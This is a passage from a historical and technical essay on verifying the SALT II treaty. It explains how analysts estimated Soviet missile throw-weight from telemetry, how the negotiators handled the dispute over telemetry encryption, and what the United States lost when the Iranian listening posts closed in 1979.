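Brandwein describes how to start such an estimate from an acceleration trace. An analyst takes the straight line that the reciprocal follows during a steady burn and extends it past burnout to the time $t_\infty$ at which it would reach zero, as if the whole missile had turned into fuel and burned away. If the engine starts at time zero and stops at $t_b$, then

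$$\frac{\text{weight left at burnout}}{\text{weight of propellant burned}} = \frac{t_\infty - t_b}{t_b}$$

Suppose that a final stage burns for 145 seconds and the line would reach zero at 181 seconds. The ratio of remaining mass to burned propellant is 36/145, or about 0.25. If the stage burned 20,000 kg of propellant, about 5,000 kg remains. This is an upper bound on throw-weight because it includes the empty stage. If the empty stage weighs 2,000 kg, the throw-weight is about 3,000 kg. The analyst can repeat the procedure for the stage below and work back to the launch-weight.

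The telemetry provides only the ratio, so the analyst has to find an actual weight another way, for example by estimating the size of the fuel tanks and the density of the fuel. Such estimates can be badly wrong. According to a CIA article on the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, the United States had telemetry on the missile from before lift-off until impact, but analysts still misidentified its propellants, and their assessment of the missile was "disappointingly wide of the mark".

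Other rules were meant to stop a country from splitting the same payload into more warheads. A MIRVed ICBM of an existing type could not carry a re-entry vehicle lighter than the lightest it had already flown with. If an existing type carried a single re-entry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the re-entry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. The logic is simple: if one re-entry vehicle takes up half the payload and the aiming device takes some of the rest, there is no room for a second of the same weight. (The half-weight rule later figured in the dispute over the SS-25.)

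An analyst can use the jump in acceleration at release to work out the re-entry vehicle's share of the mass at that moment, but the treaty limit applies to its share of the whole payload, including fuel burned before release. A 1,000 kg payload with a 480 kg re-entry vehicle breaks the rule, at 48 per cent. If the aiming device burns 60 kg of fuel before the release, the re-entry vehicle makes up 480 of the remaining 940 kg, or 51 per cent, and appears to comply. The analyst therefore has to add the burned fuel back in.

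### The one new missile

Each side could flight-test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. The effect of this limit depended on how different a missile had to be to count as new, since both countries wanted to keep modernising their old ones. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Vance told Gromyko in July 1978 that limits on new types and on modernisation were among the most important issues left. Vance had also made clear to him that any deal on new types assumed a satisfactory definition.

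Under the final definition, an ICBM was new if it differed from those tested before May 1979 in its number of stages or in the type of fuel, liquid or solid, used in any stage. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. Because the comparison was always with missiles from before May 1979, a country couldn't build a much larger missile by adding 4 per cent every few years.

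The 5 per cent margin also applied to decreases, but a missile could be lighter than that if it flew with fewer re-entry vehicles or decoys, and it could then carry less propellant as well. An analyst therefore had to find out which part of the missile had become lighter, as well as whether its total weight had fallen.

The dimensions and weights of the permitted new type could not change by more than 5 per cent after its twenty-fifth launch, or after its last launch before deployment if that came sooner. The side developing it had to announce the dates of the first launch and of the launch that fixed these values, so the other side's analysts knew which tests mattered most.

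Johnson confirms that telemetry was vital for determining payload and for telling a new type of missile from a modified old one. Its likely role in checking the other limits can be inferred from what the instruments measured.

| Limit | Quantity to measure | What telemetry contributes | Alternative source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type once tested with MIRVs counts as MIRVed | Whether re-entry vehicles go to separate aim points | Manoeuvres between releases | Radar tracks and impact points |
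| Caps on re-entry vehicles per missile | Number of release procedures, including rehearsals | Jumps in acceleration, and manoeuvres without a jump | Radar count of falling objects, which misses rehearsals |
| Minimum weight of a re-entry vehicle | Weight of each one released | Size of the jump, combined with an estimate of thrust | Radar measurement of slowing in the atmosphere |
| Single re-entry vehicle at least half of throw-weight | Ratio of the two weights | The ratio at release, corrected for burned fuel | Separate, less certain estimates of each weight |
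| Ceilings on launch-weight and throw-weight | Both weights, for the missile and for the SS-18 or SS-19 | Ratios of weights from the acceleration trace | Missile size from photographs; radar tracks |
| New type: 5 per cent on launch-weight and throw-weight | Change in each weight since May 1979 | The same ratios, compared across tests | The same, with larger errors |
| New type: 5 per cent on length and diameter | Outside dimensions | Little directly; fuel use gives a rough check on tank size | Photographs of the missile or its container |
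| New type: number of stages and kind of fuel | Engine burns; liquid or solid fuel | Gaps in acceleration; readings from pumps and tanks | Infrared observation of the exhaust; photographs |

### Why 5 per cent is hard

To check the ceiling of 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers, an analyst has to identify the silos, determine which belong to a MIRVed type, and count them. Analysts can get this wrong, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged that the United States had underestimated how fast the Soviet Union deployed some weapons. But counting a silo does not require measuring it precisely, and ten extra silos would add only about 1 per cent to the permitted force.

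For the imaginary missile above, 5 per cent of the throw-weight is 150 kg. An error of 3 per cent in the weight of the propellant, or 8 per cent in the weight of the empty stage, would be enough to produce a difference of that size.

The comparison adds a further difficulty because the old missile's weight is also an estimate. Suppose that each estimate has a standard error of 5 per cent and that the errors are independent. The error in the difference is then about

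$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7 \text{ per cent}$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, a missile that is actually 4 per cent heavier, and therefore legal, appears to break the limit about 44 per cent of the time. One that is 10 per cent heavier appears legal about 24 per cent of the time, while one that is 25 per cent heavier almost never appears legal.

Averaging data from many tests reduces random error. It doesn't reduce the error from a mistaken assumption about the fuel, although that error may partly cancel out if it affects both missiles equally. Given these numbers, the rule would work fairly well for detecting another jump like the one from the SS-11 to the SS-19, but poorly for settling disputes about small changes.

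Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator who opposed the treaty, thought it was unverifiable. In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, Humphrey (1980) cited reports that American estimates of Soviet missile volumes were uncertain by about 10 per cent, and asked how anyone could verify a 5 per cent change from such a baseline. His comparison is wrong because the treaty has no 5 per cent limit on volume. It limits length and diameter separately, and a missile 5 per cent larger in both has about 16 per cent more volume. His concern applies much better to throw-weight, which photographs do not show.

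Humphrey's evidence on timing is more persuasive. He wrote that the SS-19 first flew in early 1973 and that American intelligence took until early 1975 to estimate its size and throw-weight confidently enough to question the Soviet Union about it. The United States still had its posts in Iran at the time. Analysts can recognise a new missile much faster. Brandwein recalls in *The SS-8 Controversy* that they immediately identified a rocket launched from Tyuratam on 2 February 1961 as a new type. But the treaty required them to find differences of a few per cent between missiles that might look very similar.

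### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means measuring what the other side is doing, and verification means judging whether it complies with the treaty. An intelligence agency might report that a missile's throw-weight has risen by 9 per cent, give or take 7 percentage points. Someone then has to decide whether that is a violation. The true increase could be 4 per cent, which is legal, and the treaty doesn't specify how sure a government must be before it complains.

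The government must also decide whether a complaint is worth the intelligence it would reveal. Earle's remark about the domed antennas won an argument, but according to Johnson it also set off a debate in Washington about how much intelligence negotiators could disclose. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called monitoring "only the first step" and warned that the ability to detect violations would be little use without the will to pursue them. Humphrey argued that analysis and enforcement were more serious problems than collection.

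The Committee's ratings covered only monitoring. In October 1979 it judged that the United States could monitor most of the counting rules with high or high-to-moderate confidence. It found that the limits on missile characteristics were far harder to monitor and depended on many collection systems working together, but it still expected high to moderate confidence for most of them. It expected only low confidence for a few provisions.

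These ratings assumed that the Soviet Union kept to its existing practices. The Committee warned that a combination of changes, some of which the treaty permitted, could make missile characteristics much harder to monitor.

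## How did the two sides agree on a rule about encryption?

In its ratings, the Senate committee assumed that certain Soviet practices would continue, but one of them was already changing. According to Johnson, American listeners found the first evidence in 1974 that the Soviet Union could encrypt telemetry. Soviet engineers encrypted the telemetry from tests of some missiles but not others. In 1978 they also began encrypting re-entry telemetry, on a missile whose name the censors removed from Johnson's history. Johnson calls the encryption of re-entry telemetry "a direct threat to verification".

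### Why the Soviet Union encrypted

The simplest explanation is ordinary military secrecy. A rival who can read telemetry learns about a missile's engines, guidance and weak points, so there is reason to encrypt it with or without a treaty. The US Air Force had come to the same view. According to messages attached to Brandwein's worried note of July 1972, the American encryption plan came from an Air Force regulation. Starting in 1974, the Air Force was to encrypt transmissions of any test data that became classified once engineers had processed them. Soviet planners may well have reasoned the same way at about the same time.

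Ordinary secrecy also fits the selective pattern, since armed forces guard some programmes more closely than others, but so does an attempt to hide whatever a treaty limits. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a Heritage Foundation paper critical of the SALT agreements, describes a charge that the Soviet Union had encrypted telemetry from tests of the SS-20. The SS-20 was a medium-range missile outside the SALT limits, which suggests ordinary secrecy. But its two stages were the first two stages of the SS-16, an ICBM, so there was also a treaty-related reason to hide its performance.

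The same paper reports that Americans later decoded the SS-20 telemetry. They concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast, and that replacing the ballast with fuel would give it intercontinental range. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Robinson's official source that the Soviet Union used a one-time code, with a fresh random key for every message, that was "all but impossible" to decipher. Perhaps the Soviet Union changed its system between the two sets of tests, or perhaps the analysts worked from channels that it had left unencrypted.

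A second explanation is that the Soviet Union encrypted telemetry to have something to trade in the negotiations. The timing of two tests fits this explanation but may be a coincidence. On 29 July 1978, 17 days after Vance had brought up the limits on new missile types with Gromyko, the Soviet Union carried out the test that Washington would treat as its main example of unacceptable encryption. It encrypted another test on 21 December, while Vance and Gromyko were meeting in Geneva. However, the Soviet Union had been able to encrypt for at least four years by then, and missile tests take a long time to prepare. It is also hard to see what Moscow got in exchange. In Vance's reports from Geneva, Gromyko presses him on cruise missiles and pilotless aircraft but never offers to give up encryption in return.

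Robinson gives better evidence that politics played some part. He reports that the United States complained about encryption in the Standing Consultative Commission while SALT I was in force, and that the Soviet Union then stopped encrypting until the recent tests. A purely military need for secrecy would not have disappeared because of a complaint. However, his sources are unnamed officials, and the pause could have had a technical cause.

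The third explanation is that spies had told Moscow how much the United States relied on telemetry. One of Robinson's sources, an American weapons expert, said the Soviet Union had been working on recoverable data tapes since it discovered this reliance. He didn't say when or how Moscow had found out. The obvious suspect is Christopher Boyce, a clerk at TRW, the California company that built the RHYOLITE satellites. Boyce and a friend sold secrets to the Soviet embassy in Mexico City from 1975 until their arrest in January 1977.

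These dates rule him out as the cause of a capability that the Americans had detected in 1974. He could still have influenced what came later, but that explanation fits poorly. RHYOLITE was poor at intercepting telemetry from re-entry, so a government reacting to news of those satellites would have had little reason to extend encryption to that phase. The Soviet Union also did not need a spy to learn that Americans were listening, because its own tracking crews had watched American ships sail into the middle of their formations. However, a spy could have told Moscow how well the Americans could hear, which was more valuable to know.

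Secrecy is therefore the best explanation for why the Soviets began encrypting telemetry. Political motives are more plausible for 1978, when encryption spread to re-entry data while the two sides were negotiating a treaty that limited re-entry vehicles. American sources can't settle the question, because the decision was made in Moscow.

### A word the negotiators could not use

In the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), Don Oberdorfer recounts that for several years American negotiators under Nixon, Ford and Carter had orders not to mention telemetry, although they were trying hard to restrict "deliberate concealment measures".

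Suppose, for example, that the United States asks the Soviet Union to leave four channels unencrypted: acceleration, chamber pressure, tank level, and the orientation of the post-boost vehicle. Soviet engineers then know that the Americans can pick these four channels out of about fifty, and that some listening post can receive the missile's signals while it is releasing its re-entry vehicles. They can also guess fairly well which measurements the Americans have failed to identify or can get in some other way. They can then move the four measurements to different channels or transmit at lower power, neither of which is encryption.

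If the United States asks for nothing specific, it protects all of this information but gets a vague rule. It then has to argue later about what the rule means, and it may have to disclose the same information to win.

Johnson writes that the NSA was concerned about encryption but opposed letting negotiators discuss specifics, because this would reveal what American interception could do. The agency processed the telemetry and had the most to lose from encryption, yet it argued against discussions that might have produced a clear rule. Its position was rational because a treaty might fail or expire, and Soviet engineers would still know what they had learned about which channels mattered.

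However, it was hardly a secret that the Americans were intercepting telemetry. By June 1978 the Heritage Foundation could publish a discussion of SS-20 telemetry. The details still worth protecting were which channels the Americans had identified, how accurately they could calibrate them, and where they were listening from.

According to Oberdorfer, who gives no date, a Soviet negotiator eventually used the word "telemetry" himself, which opened up the subject. This account is somewhat at odds with Robinson's report of an earlier complaint in the Standing Consultative Commission. The rules may have been looser there, since the Commission met in private, or the American complaint may have referred only to "concealment".

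### A total ban considered and dropped

American officials were discussing encryption openly among themselves by July 1977. That month, the Special Coordination Committee, where senior officials settled their positions for the talks, met under Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records a decision to push for a ban on "all forms of telemetry denial", such as encryption and "encapsulation", which presumably meant storing the data in a capsule for engineers to recover.

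Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, reserved judgment on whether to put the proposal to the Soviet Union at that time. The summary doesn't give his reason. As an intelligence chief, he may have worried about drawing attention to telemetry, or he may just have thought the timing was wrong.

Encryption became a serious issue in the talks a year later. Burt (1979), in *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, a New York Times report, dates this to a July 1978 test in which an SS-18 sent much of its telemetry in code. This is almost certainly the 29 July test that Vance later cited to Gromyko. It may also be the start of the re-entry encryption that Johnson describes, but the deletions in his history make it impossible to be sure.

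Vance was in Moscow from 21 to 24 October, according to the State Department's *July–December 1978*. Beecher (1978) reports in the Boston Globe article *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* that the Soviet side rejected an American proposal there for a written understanding on which test data each country could scramble. So within three months of the July test, the United States had offered to have the conversation that the NSA wanted to avoid. According to Johnson, the urgency of the problem forced the negotiators to act.

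Turner now wanted a total ban. Beecher's sources said Turner had warned the White House that without one he would have to tell the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify. This was a serious threat, because the treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and few witnesses would carry more weight on verification than the head of the CIA.

Other officials resented the pressure. Some told Burt that Turner had exaggerated the importance of telemetry and set back the chances of a treaty, and that other agencies doubted whether a firm stand on encryption was useful. Both sides had a point, because counting the silos and submarines at the core of the treaty did not depend on telemetry, but checking the limits on throw-weight and release procedures did. Turner's critics were right only if those limits mattered much less than the counts.

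It is not clear whether the United States ever proposed a total ban to Moscow. Burt reports that American negotiators tried in the autumn to get a ban on "such encoding" and failed. Oberdorfer writes that the United States did not propose a ban on all encoding, mainly because negotiators argued that the Soviet Union would never accept it. Burt was most likely referring to the more limited proposal that Beecher describes. If so, the United States never offered a total ban, although the committee chose it as its position in July 1977 and it was under serious consideration in early December 1978.

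### Three days in Geneva

Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva from 21 to 23 December 1978. When a reporter asked how far apart they were, Gromyko held his hands about a foot apart and called the gap "medium", according to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*.

Each side had its own draft of the rule on encryption. Vance reported on 22 December that he understood Gromyko had accepted the principle of a ban on denying telemetry when this impeded verification, during their talks the day before. He told Gromyko that the American draft expressed this principle. Gromyko defended his own draft, which used the word "provided", presumably to allow each side to encrypt provided that this didn't impede verification. He insisted that this wording created a real obligation, and said the Standing Consultative Commission could consider disputes about it.

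Vance told Washington that he would seek a more basic concession, an acknowledgment that denying telemetry could impede verification. The Soviet side had been claiming that telemetry was irrelevant to verification, and Gromyko had not withdrawn the claim. If it were true, encrypting telemetry could never impede verification, and neither draft would forbid anything. Vance left the wording to the heads of the two delegations, Ralph Earle and Viktor Karpov, and told Gromyko that any change to the American draft would need Carter's approval.

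On the morning of 23 December the two ministers talked for three hours, mostly alone and without interpreters. Vance (1978) reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that he read Gromyko a paragraph from his instructions to the effect that encryption like that of 29 July would impede verification, even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict him. He confirmed that he accepted a modified text and said he would recommend it to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

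Carter wrote on his copy of the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time." He was probably reacting to Gromyko's positions on other issues, not to the encryption rule. In the same meeting, Gromyko had taken a new, harder line on unarmed pilotless aircraft, and he still wanted the treaty's temporary protocol to run for three years.

Vance's message does not identify who wrote the instruction. Brzezinski's only demonstrable role was chairing the committee that set the American position in 1977. Turner's influence is easier to see in the content, because the reference to a particular test gave the rule some of the firmness he had been asking for.

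Gromyko's silence was rather weak evidence of agreement. The State Department's editors found no other record of the meeting, so only Vance's report shows that he read out the paragraph and that Gromyko did not object. A diplomat may also stay silent to avoid an argument. Even real agreement about 29 July would have covered only encryption on that scale. It would have left unclear whether the Soviet Union was allowed to encrypt half as many channels, or different ones.

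On 21 December the Soviet Union made this worse by testing another SS-18 and encrypting its telemetry again. The test broke no agreement, since no treaty was in force and Vance didn't read out his paragraph until two days later. But the Carter administration felt it had to respond. Burt reported on 1 February 1979 that the administration had told Moscow that encryption like that of 21 December would violate the new treaty. Moscow had not yet replied.

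Oberdorfer writes that the United States made "strenuous efforts" in the last stages of the talks to spell out which encryption was impermissible. The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June includes none of these specifics and does not name a test, a missile or a channel as an example.

### What the text permits and forbids

Article XV(3) repeats the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment measures that impede verification. The new material is in the statements attached to it, which Carter and Brezhnev also signed. One of these, the Second Common Understanding, deals with telemetry in a single long sentence. As printed in the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), it has three parts:

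1. Each side is "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing, including its encryption".
2. Neither side may engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information, such as through the use of telemetry encryption".
3. This prohibition applies "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

Johnson's history makes the rule sound firmer than it is. He quotes a ban on encrypting "crucial missile test information" as agreed language, but those words appear in neither Article XV nor its attached statements. If the two sides had agreed on the word "crucial", someone could at least have tried to list the crucial measurements.

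The sentence begins by permitting encryption, so in practice a country that objects has to show that an exception applies. The final wording is still somewhat stronger than the "provided" formula that Gromyko had defended, because it states outright what neither side may do.

"Denial" is broader than encryption, which appears only as an example. Robinson reported in April 1979 that the draft did not specifically rule out recoverable tapes. Under the final text, the United States could argue that using them was also denial. But the treaty does not require anyone to transmit anything, so it is unclear whether a country "denies" a measurement it never broadcast. A country could also fit fewer instruments, and a listener could not know what was missing.

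The word "deliberate" is harder to interpret. The First Agreed Statement defines deliberate concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". Because this definition depends on purpose, the Soviet Union could say that it encrypted to protect military secrets, as the US Air Force had planned to do, and that any effect on verification was incidental. But in the Second Common Understanding, "deliberate" describes the denial itself, and encrypting a missile test is always a choice. On this reading, a country would break the rule if it chose to encrypt and this impeded verification, whatever its purpose.

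Article XVII gives the Soviet reading some support. It lets the Standing Consultative Commission discuss "unintended impeding of verification", which implies that a country can impede verification without violating Article XV(3). But the American reading makes the Second Common Understanding useful, because if an innocent motive were a complete defence, a country could excuse almost any encryption by claiming one.

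"Impedes" means less than "prevents", but the treaty does not set a threshold. In the earlier throw-weight example, the error in the difference between the old missile and the new one was about 7 per cent. If encryption raises the error in the new missile's weight from 5 to 10 per cent, the error in the difference grows to

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 10^2} \approx 11 \text{ per cent}$$

If the new missile is really 15 per cent heavier, the chance that the estimate puts it below the 5 per cent limit rises from about 8 per cent to about 19 per cent. The United States could fairly call this an impediment, since the chance of missing the violation has more than doubled. The Soviet Union could reply that the United States would still catch the violation about four times out of five, and nothing in the text shows which side is right.

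The last phrase ties the rule to what the treaty limits. The First Common Understanding helps the United States by confirming that the ban on concealment covers every provision, including those on testing. It specifically mentions hiding which missile belongs to which launcher during tests, probably because of the camouflage netting at Tyuratam that American officials had discussed in July 1977. But the treaty does not limit accuracy. Robinson writes that Soviet negotiators cited accuracy data as something they should be free to encrypt, and under this wording they had a good case.

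The trouble is that one telemetry channel can carry data on features the treaty limits and on others it doesn't. Acceleration readings from the post-boost vehicle, for example, help to show how precisely it aims, which the treaty doesn't limit, as well as the number and weight of the re-entry vehicles it releases, which the treaty does. The Soviet Union could encrypt such a channel to protect the data on aiming and also deprive the United States of the data on re-entry vehicles. One of Robinson's officials said that if encryption hid the fuel-flow data, the missile's range, launch-weight and throw-weight would all be hard to determine.

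An explicit exception in the Second Agreed Statement also allows both sides to keep testing penetration aids such as decoys, even though decoys are meant to deceive observers. The exception was hard to avoid because neither country was going to give up decoys, but it made some concealment during re-entry plainly legal.

### Rowny's "Catch 22"

Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the American delegation, thought the encryption rule was a mistake. In an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he says that in December 1978 "we gave in to a 'Catch 22'". He lists the rule among the concessions that made him unable to support the treaty, along with the Soviet monopoly on heavy missiles and the exclusion of the Soviet Backfire bomber from the count.

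The wording of the Second Common Understanding could create a Catch-22, a rule that defeats anyone who tries to use it, named after Joseph Heller's novel. The United States can object to encryption only if it impedes verification. To show that it does, the United States has to know what the encrypted channels contain, and it doesn't know this because they are encrypted.

If the Soviet Union starts to encrypt a familiar missile's re-entry telemetry, American analysts can compare the new recordings with the old unencrypted ones and work out roughly what they have lost. This is probably why Vance could be so definite about 29 July. A new missile has no earlier recordings, so the analysts can only guess which instruments' readings are encrypted. The rule therefore works worst for new missiles, where the United States needed it most, because it had to decide whether a missile really was a new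 type.

The second catch is that even if the analysts know exactly what they have lost, the United States can't complain to the Soviet Union without explaining the loss, which reveals what the analysts used to be able to measure.

A total ban would have avoided both problems. A listener can usually recognise an encrypted signal without being able to read it, so the United States could have complained about the encryption without discussing any channel. But a ban on encryption alone would have encouraged the Soviet Union to switch to recoverable tapes, and a ban on every form of denial would have required the two sides to agree on what each must broadcast. A ban would also have bound the United States, whose own Air Force had wanted to encrypt.

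The negotiators' main answer to critics was that Moscow would have refused, and they were probably right. Moscow had turned down a milder proposal in October, and in December Gromyko was still reluctant to admit that telemetry mattered at all. Critics could fairly respond that nobody knows what Moscow would have done if the United States had offered something valuable in return, such as tighter limits on its own cruise missiles. But that would have been a large concession, and Washington already found the cruise missile limits hard to accept.

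Without the compromise, the treaty would probably have contained only the general ban on concealment, and the Soviet government could have maintained that the ban did not cover telemetry. The Second Common Understanding was a real gain because it put in writing that denying telemetry could violate the treaty. But it still left each government to judge its own conduct. Oberdorfer reports that American negotiators conceded at the time that deciding when encryption went too far was a "judgment call". The Standing Consultative Commission could discuss such a judgment but had no power to overrule it, and under Article XVII each side supplied information about its tests only "on a voluntary basis".

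## What did the United States lose in Iran in 1979, and did it recover it?

Early in 1979, while negotiators were still finishing SALT II, the Iranian revolution closed two CIA ground stations in northern Iran, code-named TACKSMAN, within about a month of each other. They were the US ground stations best placed to intercept telemetry from Soviet missiles as they climbed from Tyuratam. Their loss mattered to the encryption dispute because a rule about encryption helps only a country that can intercept the signal. By April, senators were asking whether anyone could still verify the treaty.

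### The Shah's garden

The older post began as EGGSHELL, a clandestine site at the Shah's hunting palace outside Behshahr, near the Caspian Sea. According to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*, the CIA considered the site temporary and wanted it mainly to intercept Soviet communications, though it might also pick up telemetry from Kapustin Yar. The agency staffed it with people on short assignments. Later the post also began collecting telemetry from Tyuratam, and the CIA made it permanent and built housing for families.

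Accounts disagree about when the CIA's listening post in northern Iran opened. An Iranian web page in FAS's *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024), a collection of press reports and recollections, dates the CIA's bases there from 1955. But the page is converting the Iranian year 1334, which ran until March 1956, so the date could be early 1956. A Washington Post report of May 1979 in the same collection says the post started "20 years ago", or about 1959. The Space Review, drawing on Bernard's official history for the NSA, gives 1958. This is the best date, because it comes from an official history and the newspaper was probably rounding. If Americans were listening from Iran before 1958, they were not getting much telemetry, since the only land sites producing useful telemetry from 1956 to 1958 were at Sinop, Samsun and Trabzon in Turkey.

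Hashem Berenjian, an Iranian general, testified at his trial after the revolution that the Shah had handed his private garden at Behshahr to the CIA. Berenjian's air force supplied guards and about 250 students a year, but he said it had no control over the site. As a defendant in a revolutionary court, he had good reason to play down his own part. But if he was right about who owned the land, the CIA's position there depended on the Shah staying in power.

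The second post, Tacksman II, opened in 1964 near Kabkan, in the mountains of the north-east. It stood at 6,500 feet, about 650 miles from Tyuratam, much closer than any other American station. Philip McCabe, who worked there in 1973 and 1974, told the New York Times that 15 to 18 Americans ran it at a time, while another three or four rested at a base in the valley. A plane from Tehran normally collected the recordings, but after an important test a staff member carried them to the United States by hand within 29 hours.

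Iran became more important as the United States lost other sites. The lease on a listening post at Peshawar, Pakistan, expired in 1968, and the Americans had left by 1970. The Space Review reports that Tacksman and a new system called RAINFALL, probably a satellite, took over much of Peshawar's work. Turkey suspended American operations for three years from 1975 in response to an arms embargo. The network had therefore already lost some of its spare capacity before the Iranian revolution.

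The Iranian posts also did work that had little to do with missile telemetry. Eugene Poteat, a CIA engineer, describes a project called Melody at a site on the Caspian shore, presumably Behshahr. Its antennas followed Soviet missiles in flight and picked up signals reflecting off them from Soviet missile-defence radars nearly a thousand miles away. At Kabkan the CIA installed a telescope, Lazy Cat, to detect Soviet lasers aimed at satellites, but never used it. When officials later argued about how much the United States had lost, only some of them counted work like this.

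### What a mountain in Iran could hear

Rearranging the earlier line-of-sight formula gives the height a missile must reach before a station at height $h_s$ and distance $D$ from the launch site can hear it:

$$h \approx \frac{\left(D-\sqrt{2Rh_s}\right)^2}{2R}$$

The table compares the two Iranian posts with Trabzon for a hypothetical missile that rises with a steady upward acceleration of 12 m/s², reaching a height of $6t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds. Its engines follow the timetable in Brandwein's example, with the second stage burning from 105 to 250 seconds after launch. The distances for Behshahr and Trabzon come from map coordinates, and the heights of both sites are guesses.

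| Station | Distance from Tyuratam | Station height | Missile height when first heard | Time after launch | Part of second-stage burn heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabkan | 1,050 km | 2.0 km | 62 km | 102 s | all 145 s |
| Behshahr | 1,310 km | 0.3 km | 122 km | 143 s | last 107 s |
| Trabzon | 1,970 km | 0.3 km | 286 km | 218 s | last 32 s |

Part of this advantage came from Kabkan's altitude. A station at sea level and the same distance could not have received the missile's signals until it reached 87 km, about 18 seconds later. These figures are rough because they ignore the slight bending of radio waves around the Earth, the hills that block them, and the missile's eastward motion, which takes it farther from Turkey as it climbs.

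The lost seconds matter because analysts estimate throw-weight from the straight line that the reciprocal of the acceleration follows during the last stage's burn. With random noise and a constant sampling rate, the error in the slope of that line is proportional to $T^{-3/2}$, where $T$ is the length of the recording. Relative to Kabkan, the errors at the other two stations would be larger by factors of

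$$\left(\frac{145}{107}\right)^{3/2} \approx 1.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{145}{32}\right)^{3/2} \approx 9.6$$

Behshahr could therefore have replaced Kabkan tolerably well, but Trabzon could not. The rule depends on differences of 5 per cent, so an error nearly ten times that size makes the estimate almost useless.

In this example, even Kabkan misses the whole first-stage burn, which an analyst needs to estimate launch-weight. Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) reported that the Iranian posts and satellites together revealed the length, diameter and launch-weight of Soviet missiles. Much of the information on length and diameter probably came from the satellites. Kabkan's data on the upper stage would have been one input to a larger calculation of launch-weight.

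### Two evacuations

The CIA's technicians abandoned Behshahr on 31 January 1979, the day before Ayatollah Khomeini returned to Tehran. (The Space Review's article on Lazy Cat dates the evacuation to January 1978, a year too early.) Revolutionaries captured the staff at Kabkan, who did not get out until late February. By 2 March the government was saying that all 22 technicians from the outpost had left Iran.

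In May, William Branigin of the Washington Post found about 50 Iranian airmen guarding Behshahr, with orders to keep everything as the Americans had left it until the two governments decided what to do. The air conditioning was still cooling the radar dome, and machinery was humming behind locked doors. This led to speculation that the post was still sending data to the United States by satellite, but a source told Branigin that it could not work without technicians.

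The Americans had left in a hurry. Their clothes were still in the houses, and six unused metal barrels for destroying documents stood next to the dome. Branigin's source said that someone had "taken care of" the secret coding equipment, but it was unclear whether any classified manuals remained. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Get U.S. Fighters* later relayed a claim by a single writer, Yossef Bodansky, in Jane's Defence Weekly that Iran had let Soviet specialists examine the posts.

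If the specialists did visit, they may have learned less than Washington feared. McCabe recalled that Soviet aircraft had flown a few hundred feet above Kabkan and photographed the antennas, whose size and shape showed which frequencies the Americans were monitoring. Manuals or logs would have been more valuable because they might have shown which channels the analysts had identified.

### Five years or one year

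In a closed session in April, CIA director Turner gave the Senate Intelligence Committee his estimate of the damage, which leaked within days. He reportedly said that the United States could not fully make up for the loss until 1984. Jake Garn, a Republican from Utah, concluded that nothing could replace the posts before then and that verifying the treaty would be impossible. The biographical note to Garn (1979), *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, shows that he sat on the committee, so he was not relying on newspaper reports.

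Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, replied on 17 April that regaining all of the lost capability would take until 1983 or 1984, which agrees with Turner. He said that regaining enough of it to verify SALT II adequately would take "about a year" (statement printed in The New York Times, *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80*, 1979). Both estimates depended on how fast the United States could carry out programmes already under way.

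A CIA spokesman endorsed both figures. Burt (1979) reports in *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues* that the spokesman said much of what the Iranian posts had collected was irrelevant to verifying the agreement. This is plausible because the treaty did not limit Soviet lasers, missile-defence radars or most military communications, so the United States could lose all its information on them without losing any ability to check compliance with SALT II.

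Turner and Brown did not contradict each other, but the White House was still furious with Turner. Press secretary Jody Powell accused senators of leaking a "distorted" version of the testimony. Aides also complained that Turner would not say publicly whether the treaty was verifiable. Turner called that a "political question" and would discuss only how well the United States could monitor particular provisions. His distinction was correct but awkward for an administration that needed the CIA director's endorsement.

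Brown's one-year figure needed more defending than the five-year one, because even a year is a long time to be unable to verify a treaty that might soon be in force. Yet on 18 April he told CBS that the United States would be able to verify the agreement from the moment it was ratified. He reasoned that a new Soviet ICBM needs about 20 test flights over several years, so the United States could miss some and still judge the whole programme.

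He was right about flights missed at random. If American sensors have an even chance of recording each of 20 tests, they will record ten on average, and the chance of recording fewer than five is only about 0.6 per cent. If the tests are spread evenly over four years, the sensors would miss five of them during a complete one-year blackout.

Losing Kabkan meant losing the same part of every flight from Tyuratam, unless another sensor covered it. If no sensor can receive a missile's telemetry between 102 and 143 seconds after launch, 20 tests produce 20 recordings with the same gap. Brown acknowledged that the remaining systems might miss some data even from flights they observed. But his argument about the number of tests does not solve that problem, and checking a 5 per cent limit requires good data as well as many recordings.

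### Looking for a replacement

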